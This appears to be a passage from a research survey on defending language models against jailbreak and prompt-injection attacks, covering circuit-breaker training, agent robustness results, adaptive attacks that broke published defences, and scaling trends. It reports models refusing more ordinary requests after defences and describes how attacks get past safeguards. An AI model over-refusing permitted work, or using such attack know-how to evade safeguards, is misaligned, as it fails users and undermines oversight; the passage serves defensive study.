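Representation rerouting, also known as "circuit breakers", involves no attack during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to disrupt the model's internal processing once it starts producing a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a new one with two losses:

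rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_new(harmful text), h_original(harmful text)))

retain loss = ‖h_new(ordinary text) − h_original(ordinary text)‖

Here h is the representation in a chosen inner layer. The first loss is zero once the new representation of harmful text is perpendicular to the old one, so the later layers no longer receive the information required to continue the answer. The second loss keeps representations of ordinary text unchanged, much as FARE does for image encoders. During training, the weight on the rerouting loss halves, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to match it.

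The last column shows how often each model refused requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The average success rate covers nine attacks and one test without an attack.

| Model | MT-Bench | Average attack success | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 7.60 | 76.7% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 6.00 | 31.7% | – |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 7.53 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
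| Llama-3-8B, original | 8.05 | 38.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 8.00 | 3.8% | 6.2% |

Rerouting reduced average attack success by about 90% on both models and lowered the MT-Bench score by less than 1%. But on Llama-3, refusals of ordinary requests nearly tripled, from about 2.2% to about 6.2%.

Protection also depended on how closely the harmful text used in training resembled the harm the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues say that rerouting can't stop an ordinary evasion attack, such as one that makes a vision-language model call a cat a dog, because neither label is harmful.

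### Garbled answers and failed tasks

A defence that disrupts representations may also make the model reply to harmless requests with nonsense, which counting refusals can miss. *AnchorRep* (2026) proposes measuring this separately as a "benign garble rate", after finding that defences applied to early layers could reduce attack success to 0% while producing garbled text. Sheshadri's group identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they would have counted garbled replies as answers.

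The loss in clean performance can be much larger when a model has to complete tasks. *PIPETTE* (2026) trained agents, which are models that use tools such as email, to resist prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The table shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy supplied answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself.

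| Model and source of training attacks | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

The loss ranges from one task for Qwen to more than half of the tasks Llama could originally do, so it depends heavily on the training method and the model. *PIPETTE* also reports that training on more attacks, and more successful ones, did not guarantee better robustness, probably because the attacks didn't cover enough different strategies. McFadden's group gave a similar explanation for their malware results.

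### What later tests found

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) found that rerouted models were far less robust to embedding attacks than Zou's group had reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) then tested 12 well-known language-model defences of various kinds with stronger adaptive attacks and fully or substantially broke all of them.

Even without stronger attacks, results from different papers are hard to compare. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes this to differences in how each group implements the attacks. For example, Xhonneux's group measured a 0% success rate for the AutoDAN attack against R2D2, while Zou's group measured 21.1%. The 0% figure comes from only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

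Researchers have continued to develop embedding and latent training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real-text attacks to embedding attacks and takes about as long to train as CAT. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why training on altered embeddings helps against text attacks, although it analyses a much simpler model than a real chatbot.

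*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) applies CAT to prompts written by a diffusion model, much as image researchers train on generated photographs. It also removes the loss cut-offs that Xhonneux's group added, and reports that doing so improved robustness. Its baselines are CAT, latent training and circuit breakers.

### Do larger models resist attacks better?

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack unless they also have safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly with text classifiers, which let them compare models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack.

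On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to below 20% against the largest. On spam, however, one model was more vulnerable than a model about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds took it below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. But some of the tasks were easy, with even the smallest models scoring 98% or more on spam, so harder tasks might show a loss of clean accuracy that these did not.

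Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more. They were also more robust to attacks that differed slightly from those used in training, which added text at the end of the input. When the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

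Attack success fell steadily as Qwen2.5 chat models got larger, which Howe's group attribute to safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found larger Qwen2.5 chat models harder to attack with GCG, but it reports that later stages of training can undo robustness. In one comparison, attack success was 90% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, higher than after either of the two earlier stages.

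Howe's group also compared the computation that each side needs, measuring how much an attacker must use to succeed 2% of the time against a model with a given amount of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender's computation doubled, the attacker needed more, but less than twice as much, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. Larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. The largest models in this comparison had about 12 billion weights. The attacker's advantage was greater with attacks that the defender had not trained on.
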